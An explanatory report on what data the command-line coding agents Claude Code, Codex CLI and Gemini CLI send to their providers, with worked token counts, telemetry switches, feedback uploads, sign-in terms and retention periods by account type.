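# Telemetry, Logging and Data Retention in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI

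## What a command-line coding agent sends, and to whom

A command-line coding agent is a program that runs in a terminal and lets a language model read files, edit code and run commands on the developer's machine. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI are among the best known, and all three appeared in the first half of 2025. The model usually runs on servers controlled by the provider, the company that makes both the tool and the model. Every request therefore sends some text off the developer's machine, and that text can include source code, error messages, file names and anything else that appears in the terminal.

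How much text a coding agent sends, and who ends up with a copy, depends on technical and contractual details that differ between the tools and change often.

### The agent loop

In a glossary, Anthropic calls the local program the "harness". It supplies file access, command execution, permission checks and the loop that chains actions together. The model only takes in and produces text, so to read a file it must output a request for the harness to open the file and return the contents.

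*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's Codex CLI follows. The program assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the server. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to run `ls` and report the output. The program runs the tool call locally, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. This repeats until the model replies with a message and no tool call. Claude Code and Gemini CLI follow the same pattern.

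Even the first request contains information about the user's machine. Before the user's message, Codex inserts a description of its permissions, any instructions from the user's configuration, the name of the shell and the path of the working directory. In Bolin's example, that path includes his user name and the name of the project folder.

Each request also repeats the entire conversation so far, because the model does not retain it between requests. OpenAI's interface can instead store the earlier conversation on the server and let the client refer to it, but Codex did not use that option as of January 2026. Bolin's main reasons are that self-contained requests are simpler and that they suit customers with zero data retention (ZDR), an arrangement under which the provider does not store prompts and replies after answering, apart from stated exceptions. As a result, a file may be sent to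 the server dozens of times in one session.

### One task, four requests

Two Anthropic documents together give a rough picture of what leaves the machine. *How the agent loop works* describes a session that begins with the prompt "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". *Explore the context window* gives illustrative sizes for a similar bug fix, measured in tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

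| Request | What the tool adds | Tokens added | Tokens sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing instructions, project notes, environment details, the developer's prompt | 7,900 | 7,900 |
| 2 | Output of the first test run | 1,200 | 9,100 |
| 3 | Contents of `auth.ts` and `auth.test.ts` | 4,000 | 13,100 |
| 4 | The edit and the output of the second test run | 1,600 | 14,700 |

These totals are somewhat low, since they leave out the definitions of the built-in tools, which Claude Code also sends every time.

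The developer typed about 45 tokens of the first request, well under one per cent of the total. The provider's system prompt takes up 4,200 tokens, and a project file with conventions and build commands adds 1,800. The request also includes smaller items, such as notes from earlier sessions and details of the operating system, the working directory and the state of the git repository, including recent commits. No source file has left the machine yet, although the project notes may describe the code in some detail. The model replies with a request to run `npm test`, and the tests then run on the developer's computer, along with any local database they need.

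The second request contains the test output, which here shows three failures. Test output can include file paths and fragments of code, and if a test prints a password, the agent sends that to the server too. The model responds with calls to read two files.

The third request sends the full text of both files off the machine. The developer sees only a line such as "Read auth.ts" in the terminal, while the model receives 2,400 tokens of code from that file alone. When the agent runs tests, the terminal shows a pass count and the model receives the whole output. *Claude Code Demystified* presents an outside user's trace in which the tool read three source files before planning any change and added their contents to the conversation.

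The model replies to the third request with an edit and an instruction to rerun the tests. The tool changes `auth.ts` on the local disk, runs the tests, and sends both results in the fourth request. The last reply is a sentence of plain text, and the loop ends.

Over the four requests the tool has sent about 44,800 tokens, although the conversation never exceeded about 15,100. The general rule is easy to write down. If the opening request has *s* tokens and each later one adds *k*, then *n* requests send

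*ns* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens in total, which grows with the square of *n*. At the pace of this example, a session of fifty requests would send about 3.2 million tokens, while the final request would hold about 120,000. Providers reduce the cost by caching, which reuses earlier computation when the beginning of a prompt has not changed, but the tool still transmits the text. When a conversation nears the model's limit, the tool replaces the older part with a summary. That shortens future requests and does nothing about the originals, which the server has already received.

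A local session does not upload the whole codebase, whereas in a cloud session the provider copies the repository to its own virtual machine. But a local session can still draw on a wide range of material. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* (November 2026 version) says the tool can access everything in the directory where the user starts it, access files elsewhere with permission, and run any command that the user could run. A text search can also return lines from files that the model never opens. The tool sends whatever the model requests and the permission rules allow, so nobody knows in advance everything that will leave the machine.

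In this example everything went to one recipient, but extra tools can add others. Web search in Codex runs on OpenAI's side. Many developers also connect MCP servers, which are add-on programs that link the agent to outside services such as an issue tracker. Those services receive the queries the agent sends them. Users can also run Codex with a model on their own hardware, in which case the prompts need not leave that hardware.

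### Five flows and a set of local files

The traffic described so far is all inference traffic, which consists of prompts, file contents, command outputs and the model's replies. Four other kinds of data can leave the machine over separate connections, sometimes to different recipients.

Usage telemetry consists of events and counts about how the tool performs and how people use it. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Data usage* lists latency, reliability and usage patterns, and states that this logging includes no code or file paths. For the `auth.ts` task, the telemetry would include data such as the time each reply took, but nothing about the contents of `auth.ts`. As of August 2026, Google's *Gemini CLI* terms page places what it calls "usage statistics" under Google's general Privacy Policy.

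A coding agent sends an error report when the agent itself crashes or hits an exception. Output from a failing test in the developer's project is sent as inference traffic instead. Claude Code sends its error reports to Sentry, an outside error-tracking company.

Users send feedback themselves, and it can reveal more than any other data the agent sends except inference traffic, because a report about a bad session usually has to include the session. Claude Code's feedback command sends Anthropic the full conversation history, including code, and the user can also choose to open a public issue on GitHub. As of May 2026, Claude Code's session survey recorded only a satisfaction rating and asked separately for permission to upload the transcript.

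The remaining data flow goes to the customer, usually an employer, through OpenTelemetry (OTel), an open, vendor-neutral standard for describing what software is doing. OTel defines formats for metrics (numbers over time, such as tokens used per hour), logs (records of single events, such as a submitted prompt) and traces, which link the steps of one operation. A program with OTel support exports this data to a collector, a server chosen by the customer that passes the records on to a database or dashboard. A trace of the `auth.ts` task would show one developer prompt with the four model requests and the tool runs beneath it. According to a November 2026 monitoring guide from Anthropic, Claude Code's traces leave out the text of prompts and the content of tool calls by default, but an administrator can add them.

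People use "telemetry" for both OTel export and the provider's own usage data, which often causes confusion. Claude Code's debug log labels errors from the two differently. Turning on OTel export sends Anthropic no extra data, and an employer can block Anthropic's usage telemetry without losing its own dashboard.

Switching off telemetry stops the usage events, but code still leaves the machine, a point people misunderstand more often. The four requests in the table still go out unchanged because the model cannot answer without them. The provider also learns a good deal from serving those requests, whatever the local program reports. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* list the token count of each prompt and response, safety-filter triggers and IP addresses among the data Google collects while providing its paid service. A local telemetry setting has no obvious way to stop a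 server from recording such data.

Telemetry can also reach Anthropic when prompts do not. Anthropic's guide to its desktop app describes this arrangement for customers who reach Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon or Google. The app sends their conversation content only to the endpoint they have configured, but by default it still sends crash reports and product analytics to Anthropic.

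Some minor traffic falls outside all five flows, chiefly sign-in and update checks.

Claude Code also writes each message, tool use and result to a plaintext file in the user's home directory, so that the user can resume or rewind a session. After the `auth.ts` task, this transcript holds the prompt, both source files as the model saw them, and the output of both test runs. It remains after the terminal window is closed, and any program or person with access to the home directory can read it. Deleting the local file leaves any data the provider stores in place, and vice versa. If the user agrees to share a session, Claude Code uploads the raw log from disk.

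### Four questions about the same data

People discussing these tools often confuse whether the provider keeps their code with whether it trains on their code, and they ask either question when they mean the more basic one of what the provider receives. It helps to ask separately whether the provider collects the data, how long it keeps the data, who may read it, and whether it may be used to train a model, because the answer to one question rarely settles the others.

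ZDR is the clearest case of collection without storage. The provider's servers still receive `auth.ts` and the model still processes it, but the provider promises not to store it after the reply. For ordinary business accounts, as of May 2026, Anthropic stored Claude Code data for 30 days as standard but did not train generative models on it unless the customer had chosen to provide it for that purpose.

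Under the same May 2026 terms, the retention period on personal plans was five years for users who allowed their data to improve future models and 30 days for those who declined. Even when users decline, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* allows the company to analyse consumer conversations flagged for safety review and use them to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces the usage policy. Users asking whether their data is used for training therefore also need to ask which models it trains and for what purpose.

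Retention also varies by flow. Under the May 2026 terms, Anthropic kept transcripts that users sent with its feedback command for five years, even where it would have deleted the inference traffic from the same session after 30 days, so the same text could be stored in two places for different periods.

The people who may read the data include the provider's staff, its contractors, the cloud company that hosts the model, the employer that pays for the account, and anyone with access to the developer's laptop. A promise not to train on the data doesn't limit who can read it. Short retention leaves less time for access, but thirty days is ample for a reviewer or an automated check to look at a session.

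### What the sign-in method decides

Data-handling terms depend on the account, so two sessions with the same program, repository and prompt can fall under different terms. OpenAI's *Authentication* (June 2026 version) states that the sign-in method for Codex determines which administrative controls and data-handling policies apply. Usage with a ChatGPT login follows the permissions of the ChatGPT workspace and, for enterprise customers, its retention settings, while usage with an API key, a credential for paying by usage, follows the settings of the API organisation that issued the key. An OpenAI help page divides the legal terms similarly, with consumer terms for ordinary ChatGPT accounts and a services agreement for API and business customers.

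A developer who has both a personal ChatGPT subscription and an employer's API key can work on the same code under different rules depending on which login they use, and the code won't show which rules applied. OpenAI lets administrators guard against this by restricting the login method or workspace. If the credentials don't match, Codex logs the user out and exits.

Google's *Gemini CLI* terms of November 2025 similarly listed four ways to sign in, each of which could have different terms and privacy notices: a Google account with an individual Code Assist plan, a Google account with a business licence, a key for the Gemini developer API, and a key for Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. *An important update* (Lyalin and Mullen, 2026) announced that Google was moving users to a new tool, Antigravity CLI. FOSS Force's *Gemini CLI’s Short Life and Google’s Antigravity Bait‑and‑Switch* (2026)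 reported that Gemini CLI would stop serving free individual users and subscribers to Google AI Pro and Ultra on June 18, 2026, but that business licences and paid API keys would keep working.

When a customer uses a model through a cloud reseller, a company that sells another firm's models on its own platform, either company may be the data processor, the legal term for the company that handles data on the customer's behalf. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, in its version of December 2026, names Amazon as the processor for Claude on Amazon Bedrock, but Anthropic as the processor for Claude Platform on AWS, which customers also reach through Amazon. Google Cloud likewise has one version that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages. Knowing only that a company uses Claude through Amazon therefore doesn't tell a security team where its code goes. For models that require storage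 of prompts, the retained data stays within AWS on Bedrock, whereas Anthropic handles it on Claude Platform on AWS, according to Anthropic's privacy centre.

The sign-in method does not fully determine how data is handled. Within one account, a feedback upload, a safety flag or the choice of a particular model can change the retention period, and an employer's OTel collector follows the employer's own rules. But a developer who wants to know what happens to `auth.ts` should start with the account used for the session, because the answer depends on more than the tool.

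## Claude Code: telemetry, error reports and stored transcripts

Most of Claude Code's privacy defaults depend on how the developer connects to the model. A developer who connects directly to Anthropic sends it usage telemetry, and sends error reports to Sentry, unless they turn these off, while one who connects through a cloud company such as Amazon usually sends neither. The current rules come mainly from Anthropic's *Data usage* (version of June 2, 2026) and *Environment variables* (version of September 20, 2026). Most of Claude Code's privacy switches are environment variables, which are named values that a program reads from the shell or a settings file.

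### Metrics and error reports

In June 2026 Anthropic still promised that its metrics contain no code or file paths. In its September list of variables, it also said that they contain no shell commands.

That promise covers only the metrics. In its paragraph on Sentry, Anthropic describes the encryption and the opt-out but doesn't mention code or file paths. Error reports from most programs include a stack trace, a list of the functions that were running when the program crashed. A trace from Claude Code would mostly name Claude Code's own functions, but the attached message could be something like "cannot read /home/maria/acme-payments/auth.ts", which contains a user name, a client's name and a project. Claude Code may strip such details before sending the report, but confirming this would require inspecting its code or network traffic.

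As of June 2026, metrics and error reports are on by default for direct access to Anthropic and off by default on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI, Microsoft Foundry and Claude Platform on AWS. The default on Claude Platform on AWS is a little odd because Anthropic processes the prompts there. It therefore receives the customer's source code, but by default it doesn't receive metrics on response times.

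The defaults depend on the variable that selects the provider. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_USE_BEDROCK` to 1 sends model requests to Amazon and also turns off metrics, error reports and the feedback command. Some companies instead point Claude Code at their own gateway, which forwards requests to Bedrock, and they may never have set that variable. If they haven't, the documentation implies that their developers' machines still send metrics to Anthropic. Such a company should set the telemetry switch explicitly.

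Version 2.1.126 of Claude Code added an exception for host platforms, which are products that embed Claude Code and manage its connection to the model. If the host sets `CLAUDE_CODE_PROVIDER_MANAGED_BY_HOST`, metrics are on by default even when the model runs on Bedrock, Vertex AI or Foundry. Error reports and the feedback command stay off. The ordinary telemetry switch still works, but a developer who has read only that Bedrock turns telemetry off would not know to use it, and the host may not have told them that it set the variable.

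### The hostname check before a web fetch

Before Claude Code's WebFetch tool retrieves a web page, it sends the page's hostname to `api.anthropic.com`, where Anthropic checks it against a blocklist of unsafe sites. If the agent fetches `https://wiki.acme.example/payments/launch-plan`, the check sends only `wiki.acme.example`, not the rest of the address or the page's contents. The tool caches the result for five minutes, so fetching twenty pages from one site in quick succession triggers a single check.

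As of June 2026, this check runs whichever company supplies the model, and the general switch for non-essential traffic does not stop it. A developer has to turn it off separately by adding `skipWebFetchPreflight: true` to a settings file. If the check is on and a company's firewall blocks `api.anthropic.com`, WebFetch fails. With the check off, Claude Code will try to retrieve any address without consulting the blocklist, and Anthropic suggests using permission rules to limit the sites it can reach.

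The hostname check can send Anthropic the names of a company's internal servers, even if the company chose Bedrock to keep its traffic within Amazon's cloud. It matters less for most developers, since the names of a few documentation sites reveal little. In October 2025, Anthropic told Bedrock and Vertex AI customers that Claude Code disabled "all non-essential traffic" by default, without mentioning the hostname check or the session surveys. By May 2026, it listed both as exceptions that run on every provider.

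### What each switch stops

The table gives the effect of the five main switches as of September 2026. All five leave inference traffic running.

| Switch | What it stops | Optional traffic it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` | Usage metrics, session surveys, fetching of feature flags | Error reports, the feedback command, update checks, the hostname check |
| `DO_NOT_TRACK` | The same as `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` | The same as `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` |
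| `DISABLE_ERROR_REPORTING` | Error reports to Sentry | Metrics, surveys, the feedback command, update checks, the hostname check |
| `DISABLE_FEEDBACK_COMMAND` | `/feedback`, `/bug`, `/share` and feedback that Claude drafts | Metrics, error reports, surveys, update checks, the hostname check |
| `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC` | Everything in the rows above, plus automatic updates, release notes and several status checks | The hostname check, automatic set-up of the official plugin marketplace |

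Most on/off variables in Claude Code treat `1` as on and `0` as off, but `DISABLE_TELEMETRY`, `DISABLE_ERROR_REPORTING` and `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC` take effect when set to any value. A developer who writes `DISABLE_TELEMETRY=0` to keep telemetry on has therefore turned it off. `DO_NOT_TRACK`, a convention that many command-line tools share, follows the usual rule, so `DO_NOT_TRACK=0` leaves telemetry on. Treating any value as on can only reduce what Claude Code sends, so it mainly causes confusion. For instance, a team may not be able to work out why automatic updates have stopped on machines where someone set `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC` to `false`.

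Opting out of telemetry also removes features. Claude Code enables some functions through feature flags, which are remote switches that a company can turn on for some users and not others. `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` and `DO_NOT_TRACK` stop the program from fetching those flags. In September 2026 Anthropic listed more than a dozen effects, including the loss of Remote Control, which lets a user continue a local session from another device; messages between sessions on different machines; the `/import` command; and a tool called the advisor. The list also includes some faults. For example, without the flags Claude Code no longer leaves out add-on tools whose definitions Anthropic's servers would reject, so a request that includes one fails with an error.

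A separate variable, `DISABLE_GROWTHBOOK`, stops Claude Code from fetching flags but leaves the metrics running. No switch in the table turns off the metrics and keeps the flags, so a developer who wants Remote Control has to accept the metrics too, even though Anthropic could presumably deliver the flags without them. Customers on Bedrock and the other cloud routes miss the same features, because Claude Code doesn't fetch the flags there unless a host platform has set the variable described above.

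A switch's scope depends on where it is set. A variable set in the shell lasts for that terminal session, and Claude Code reads it only at startup. A variable in the user's settings file applies to all of that user's projects, while one in a project's shared settings file applies to everyone who works on that project. If a variable has different values in the shell and a settings file, Claude Code normally uses the one in the settings file. An administrator can deploy managed settings that override all of these, which is the practical way for an employer to turn off telemetry across a company.

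An employer that blocks the metrics can still collect satisfaction survey ratings by setting the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_FEEDBACK_SURVEY_FOR_OTEL`. This sends them to the employer's OpenTelemetry collector and sends nothing to Anthropic.

### From Statsig to Anthropic

In 2025 the metrics went to Statsig, a company that sells tools for feature flags and A/B tests (comparing versions of a product on different groups of users). Anthropic's August 2025 documentation described a connection from the user's machine to Statsig, and the October 27 version still named the company. By May 26, 2026, Anthropic had replaced Statsig's name with its own in the documentation. The name of the switch, the default for direct access, and the promise about code and file paths stayed the same.

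Between those versions, OpenAI agreed to buy Statsig. OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) announced the deal, which was subject to regulatory approval, on September 2, 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI buys software testing startup Statsig for $1.1B* (2025) reported the price as $1.1 billion. OpenAI was already a Statsig customer, and Statsig's founder was to lead engineering for ChatGPT and Codex, the product that competes most directly with Claude Code. OpenAI said Statsig would operate independently and keep serving its existing customers.

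Nearly eight weeks after the announcement, Anthropic's documentation still said that Claude Code sent its metrics to a company that OpenAI was buying. Anthropic says the metrics contained no source code, but figures on usage and response times would interest any competitor. Nothing in the announcement suggests that OpenAI looked at them, and Anthropic may have redirected the metrics before it updated the page.

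OpenAI's purchase of Statsig is a plausible reason for Anthropic to have dropped it, since the timing fits and the motive is plain, but there is no direct evidence for it. Anthropic gives no reason for the change in its documentation, and OpenAI's announcement does not mention Anthropic. The change could have happened at any point in the seven months between the two dated versions, and a fast-growing company might well decide to collect its own metrics whoever owned its supplier.

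Statsig has since changed hands again. Skates, who runs the analytics company Amplitude, announced in *Amplitude and Statsig Partnership* that Amplitude would take on Statsig's brand and customers. Optimizely, a competitor of both, dates the announcement to May 2026. MarTech's *Amplitude and Statsig deal raises questions for customers* reports that Amplitude received the code and the customer relationships while OpenAI kept the engineers.

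If a company stopped the metrics in 2025 by blocking Statsig's servers at the firewall, that rule no longer stops them, because they now go to Anthropic. Setting `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` worked before the change and still works.

Anthropic may not be the only company receiving Claude Code's telemetry today. Hunterbrook's *Datadog’s Big New Customer* reported that Claude Code contained code for sending telemetry to Datadog, a monitoring company, and that a feature flag controlled which users the code was active for. *Data usage* names only Anthropic and Sentry.

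### Feedback and survey uploads

Claude Code's feedback command is `/feedback`, which Anthropic called `/bug` in its 2025 documentation. As late as May 26, 2026, Anthropic described the command as sending the full conversation history, including code. According to the documentation a week later, it sends only the current session by default, and users can add other sessions from the same project from the last 24 hours or seven days. Anthropic retains feedback for five years, so a developer who includes seven days of sessions to help diagnose an intermittent bug can have a week of work on a project retained for that long.

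As of June 2026, `/feedback` on Bedrock, Vertex AI and similar routes saves the report to a folder in the user's home directory instead of sending it, and the user decides whether to pass the file to Anthropic. Claude Code does the same when it finds no Anthropic credentials on the machine. This is also new since the May version, which said only that the command was off by default on those routes.

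Claude Code occasionally shows a survey question, "How is Claude doing this session?", and records the response, even if the user chooses "Dismiss". The second question is whether to share the session transcript. The user can agree, refuse once, or tell Claude Code to stop asking. If the user agrees, the upload also includes the transcripts of any subagents (helper agents that the main one started). Anthropic keeps the uploaded transcripts for up to six months and says that it cannot use them to train its models.

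Claude Code removes text that matches known patterns for API keys and tokens before a survey upload and before writing a feedback report to the local folder. Anthropic does not describe any such step for reports that `/feedback` sends to its servers. Pattern matching works only for secrets with a recognisable format. A database password in test output usually has no such format, so a survey upload would include it along with the source code, which Anthropic says it receives unchanged.

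The ban on model training applies only to transcripts shared after a survey. Anthropic reserves the right to use transcripts sent with `/feedback` "to improve our products and services", which may or may not include model training.

### How long Anthropic keeps ordinary sessions

Users never submit most sessions as feedback, and how long Anthropic stores those sessions depends on the account type. In both May and June 2026, the standard period was 30 days for commercial customers (Team and Enterprise plans and API keys) and either five years or 30 days for personal plans, depending on the training setting.

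A company without a special agreement should still assume that Anthropic stores its sessions for 30 days. Anthropic's *API and data retention* of December 2026 seems to contradict this by stating that Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default, except for certain models that require 30-day retention. But that statement appears in a list of commitments about individual API features, and the page refers readers to a separate policy for standard retention. Its instructions for administrators also label the 30-day option "Standard data retention".

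Employers can lengthen the retention period. If an organisation's local Claude Code transcripts are available through Anthropic's Compliance API, an interface for auditors and administrators, those copies are kept for six years by default, according to the December page.

Cloud sessions, which run in Claude Code on the web, have the same retention periods as local ones. In October 2025 Anthropic said that it automatically deleted its copy of the repository when a cloud session ended. The 2026 versions omit that statement and place the code in a cloud session under the retention rules for the user's account. Users can delete a cloud session at any time, which permanently removes its event data.

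Anthropic also changed how it describes the protection of stored data. In August and October 2025 it wrote that the data Claude Code sends was "not encrypted at rest", meaning it was stored on disk in readable form. By May 2026 it said the disks were encrypted with AES-256. This protects the data if someone removes a drive from a data centre, but a person with access to the running system can still read the files.

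Claude Code keeps local transcripts under `~/.claude/projects/` for 30 days by default, and users can change this period with the `cleanupPeriodDays` setting. A nightly backup of the home directory will also copy the transcripts, and may keep them long after Claude Code has deleted the originals.

### How the five-year period arrived

The five-year periods date from an August 2025 change to Anthropic's consumer terms. Before then, Anthropic told Claude Code users that it did not train generative models on their code or prompts by default, without distinguishing between consumer and commercial accounts. It kept feedback transcripts for only 30 days, citing "their potentially sensitive nature", and said it would not train generative models on them.

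From August 28, 2025, users on the Free, Pro and Max plans could choose whether to let Anthropic use their data to train future models. Existing users had until October 8 to decide, and new users chose when they signed up. The choice covered Claude Code as well as ordinary chats, but only new and resumed sessions. Commercial customers kept their existing terms.

By October, Anthropic listed a five-year retention period for users who agreed, "to support model development and safety improvements". It did not explain why this required five years rather than one or two. Some extension makes sense, because a company needs to keep data longer than a month if it trains several generations of models on it or studies patterns of misuse that emerge slowly. The period stayed at 30 days for users who declined, and anyone could change the setting later.

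The terms are still open to objection, and the objections are stronger for code than for chat because a developer's code often belongs to someone else. A contractor with a personal Max plan can agree to training and five-year storage with one setting, and the client who owns the repository has no say. An employer can forbid personal accounts, but it can't control the setting on an account it doesn't own.

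Resuming an old session can also bring its older contents under the new terms, because Claude Code resends the earlier conversation with each new request. If a developer agreed in September and then resumed a session from early August, the files that the agent had read in August would go to Anthropic again as part of a session covered by the new terms.

Anthropic also tied training and retention to a single setting. Users who want their data deleted within a few months must refuse training, even if they would be happy to contribute to it.

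The feedback rule is the hardest part to defend on Anthropic's stated grounds. Between August and October 2025, Anthropic extended the retention period for feedback transcripts from 30 days to five years and dropped its promise not to train generative models on them, though the material was no less sensitive than before. Its stated reason for long retention concerns users who agreed to model improvement, but the feedback period applies regardless of that setting or the type of account. A commercial customer's feedback transcripts are therefore kept for five years even if its ordinary sessions are kept for 30 days.

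### The same session on three accounts

Suppose a developer runs the `auth.ts` session from the previous section on September 1, 2026, with every setting at its default. The agent looks up a page on a documentation site, and Claude Code crashes once. The developer answers the survey, agrees to share the transcript and then runs `/feedback` to report the crash. The organisation has no zero-data-retention agreement, no host platform is involved, and the model has no special retention rules.

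The table applies the documentation of June and September 2026, counting each period from the day of the session.

| | Max plan | API key | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that processes the prompts and files | Anthropic | Anthropic | Amazon |
| Training of generative models | Only if the user allows it | No, unless the organisation opts in | No, unless the customer opts in |
| End of server retention | September 1, 2031 with training allowed; October 1, 2026 without | October 1, 2026 | Depends on Amazon's terms and the customer's settings |
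| Usage metrics | To Anthropic | To Anthropic | Off |
| Crash report | To Sentry | To Sentry | Off |
| Hostname of the documentation site | To Anthropic | To Anthropic | To Anthropic |
| Survey rating | To Anthropic | To Anthropic | Sent despite the reseller |
| Transcript shared after the survey | Until March 1, 2027 at the latest | Until March 1, 2027 at the latest | Apparently the same |
| `/feedback` report | At Anthropic until September 1, 2031 | At Anthropic until September 1, 2031 | In a local folder; nothing sent |
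| Transcript on the developer's disk | Until October 1, 2026 | Until October 1, 2026 | Until October 1, 2026 |

The entry for shared transcripts on Bedrock is an inference from Anthropic's June 2026 list of cases in which the second survey question never appears. The list includes organisations with zero data retention, but not Bedrock. If the question appears there, a developer who answers "Yes" sends Anthropic a conversation that their company had routed through Amazon. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEEDBACK_SURVEY` to 1 prevents this.

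For the Max subscriber, the training setting matters far more than the choice between Max and an API key. If the subscriber refuses training, the ordinary session expires on October 1 on either account. The terms still differ in other ways, mainly in the exception for consumer sessions flagged for safety review.

A developer can also move between these columns without noticing. If the variable `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` is set, Claude Code can use that key instead of the Max subscription the developer is logged in to. In an interactive session, it asks for approval once, according to Anthropic. In non-interactive mode, which people use for scripts, it always uses the key. Interactive work may therefore fall under consumer terms, with five-year retention, while a script on the same laptop falls under commercial terms, with 30-day retention.

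Suppose the developer had set `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC` and turned off the hostname check before starting. On Bedrock, these two settings stop every data flow to Anthropic listed in the table. On a Max plan with training allowed, they stop the metrics, crash report, survey and feedback upload, but the prompts and file contents still go to Anthropic, which keeps the session until 2031.

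## Codex CLI: analytics, feedback logs and stored transcripts

OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex CLI, so outsiders can check the company's account of its telemetry against the code. One reason to do so is that Codex sends OpenAI two kinds of usage data, and the documentation describes one much more fully than the other. The documentation also uses similar names for data sent to OpenAI and data sent to the customer.

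### Anonymous metrics

By default, Codex periodically sends OpenAI a small amount of anonymous usage and health data, according to the May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. The data consists of counters, such as the number of failed requests, and histograms, which show how values such as response times are distributed. OpenAI says these metrics contain no personally identifiable information. The May version lists about 95 metrics. OpenAI's *Codex Telemetry* (2026), a set of notes from January 8, listed six and planned seven more.

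Codex labels every metric with the sign-in method (a ChatGPT login or an API key), the model name and the Codex version. Many metrics also have their own labels. `tool.call` records the tool's name and whether the call succeeded, `approval.requested` records the user's answer to a permission prompt, and `thread.started` records whether the working directory is in a git repository. Codex also reports each feature the user has changed from its default and counts the settings it imports from other agents.

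For the `auth.ts` task in the first section, Codex would count one new session, four requests to the model and five tool calls (two test runs, two file reads and an edit). It would also record the number of tokens and the time taken. This data would not include the prompt, the code or the file name. OpenAI says the tool label contains only the name of an internal tool, such as `shell` or `apply_patch`, and never the command or the patch.

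Some other labels hold names that a user or employer may have chosen. The metric `skill.injected` includes the name of a skill, a reusable set of instructions that a team can write itself. Metrics for calls to MCP servers include the tool's name and sometimes the connector's. A skill called `acme-merger-migration` would reveal a client and a project without identifying any person. OpenAI's promise about personal information doesn't rule out sending such names. Codex may filter them first, which someone could check by reading the code.

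*Codex CLI Governance APIs* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that users asked for a command to preview the metrics and that OpenAI declined, preferring documentation. Developers who want to see what Codex actually transmits therefore have to intercept its traffic.

### Events with a session identifier

In March 2026 OpenAI began adding a second stream, which it calls analytics events. OpenAI's *Commit Graph* (2026), a log of changes to the analytics code, includes samples from engineers' test sessions. One sample, from April 9, describes a compaction, in which Codex replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary. The event contains identifiers for the session and turn, the versions of Codex and macOS, the processor type, and the start and finish times. It also records that the compaction reduced the conversation from 20,170 tokens to 4,830.

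None of that is source code, but the session identifier lets OpenAI connect all the events from one session, which it could not do with the documented metrics. A change made on April 20 also lists analytics among the requests that carry the user's ChatGPT credentials. OpenAI reverted it a day later, along with the rest of an unfinished identity feature, so it is weak evidence about the released program. If the events do carry credentials, OpenAI can link them to an account, and the word "anonymous" is accurate only for the metrics.

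According to the same log, OpenAI removed sensitive fields from an event before release. Codex can have a second agent review requests for permission to run a command. On April 10, OpenAI defined an event to measure these reviews. On April 20, it removed several fields, including raw commands, working directories, file paths, network hosts and the reviewer's rationale. Codex began producing the event without those fields on April 22, but the event still includes network ports and the labels of MCP tools.

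The events for new sessions were at first behind a feature flag named `GeneralAnalytics`. In April, Vaughan wrote that analytics were on by default as of version 0.120.0, except in some jurisdictions, and described the change as enabling "general analytics". He was probably describing this second stream, since the metrics had been in place since January. That would explain why he reported a new default in April, although OpenAI's documentation presents the default as long-standing.

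Setting `enabled = false` under `[analytics]` in `~/.codex/config.toml` turns analytics off. *Advanced Configuration* mentions this setting only for the metrics. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* describes it more broadly as the switch for analytics on the machine, so it should stop both streams.

It presumably doesn't affect the metadata that Codex sends with the prompt in each inference request. Since April 14 this metadata has shown whether a user or a subagent started the session.

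### What "nothing is sent" refers to

The notes of January 8 contain the sentence "By default, exporters are disabled and nothing is sent," which refers only to OpenTelemetry export to the customer's collector. The sentence appears under the heading "Tracing" and seems to contradict the default for metrics, but OpenAI listed the metrics in a separate part of the notes, where the paragraph on configuration was still a to-do item. According to the commit history in *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of the Codex repository, OpenAI deleted the file the next day, but people can still find the sentence in copies of the repository.

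The confusion also arises because Codex uses OpenTelemetry code for its own metrics, which puts the settings for the two kinds of data side by side. As of June 2026, the defaults were as follows.

| Setting | What it controls | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `otel.exporter` | Logs of requests, prompts and tool results, sent to the customer's collector | Off |
| `otel.trace_exporter` | Traces, sent to the customer's collector | Off |
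| `otel.metrics_exporter` | Destination of the metrics | `statsig` |
| `analytics.enabled` | Usage data sent to OpenAI | Depends on the client |
| `feedback.enabled` | Whether users can submit `/feedback` | On |

The value `statsig` refers to the analytics company that OpenAI agreed to buy in 2025. OpenAI's *codex-otel* (2026) describes the value as a built-in shortcut for sending metrics to Statsig's servers. Setting `otel.exporter` to `none` only confirms the default for logs, and Codex continues to send metrics.

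Whether analytics are on by default depends on the client, because several programs share the Codex engine. One of them, `codex app-server`, lets other software run Codex in the background. In January 2026, OpenAI's *feat(app-server): add an --analytics-default-enabled flag* turned analytics off by default for programs that use this server and added a flag to turn them on. OpenAI's VS Code extension sets that flag. OpenAI's *Commit graph* (2026) records a change around the start of March that enabled analytics in `codex exec`, which people use for scripts, and in `codex mcp-server`. A developer can therefore run the same engine with analytics on in a terminal and off in another company's editor, without having chosen either setting.

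Where a developer sets the switch also matters, because Codex reads a project's own `.codex/config.toml` if the user has marked the project as trusted, and those values override the user's. Codex ignores certain keys in project files, including `otel`, so a malicious repository can't redirect a developer's logs to someone else's server. Neither the May nor the June list of ignored keys includes `analytics` or `feedback`, so a trusted repository could apparently turn analytics back on for a developer who had turned them off. Vaughan describes a file called `requirements.toml` whose values users cannot override, so an employer can use it to prevent this.

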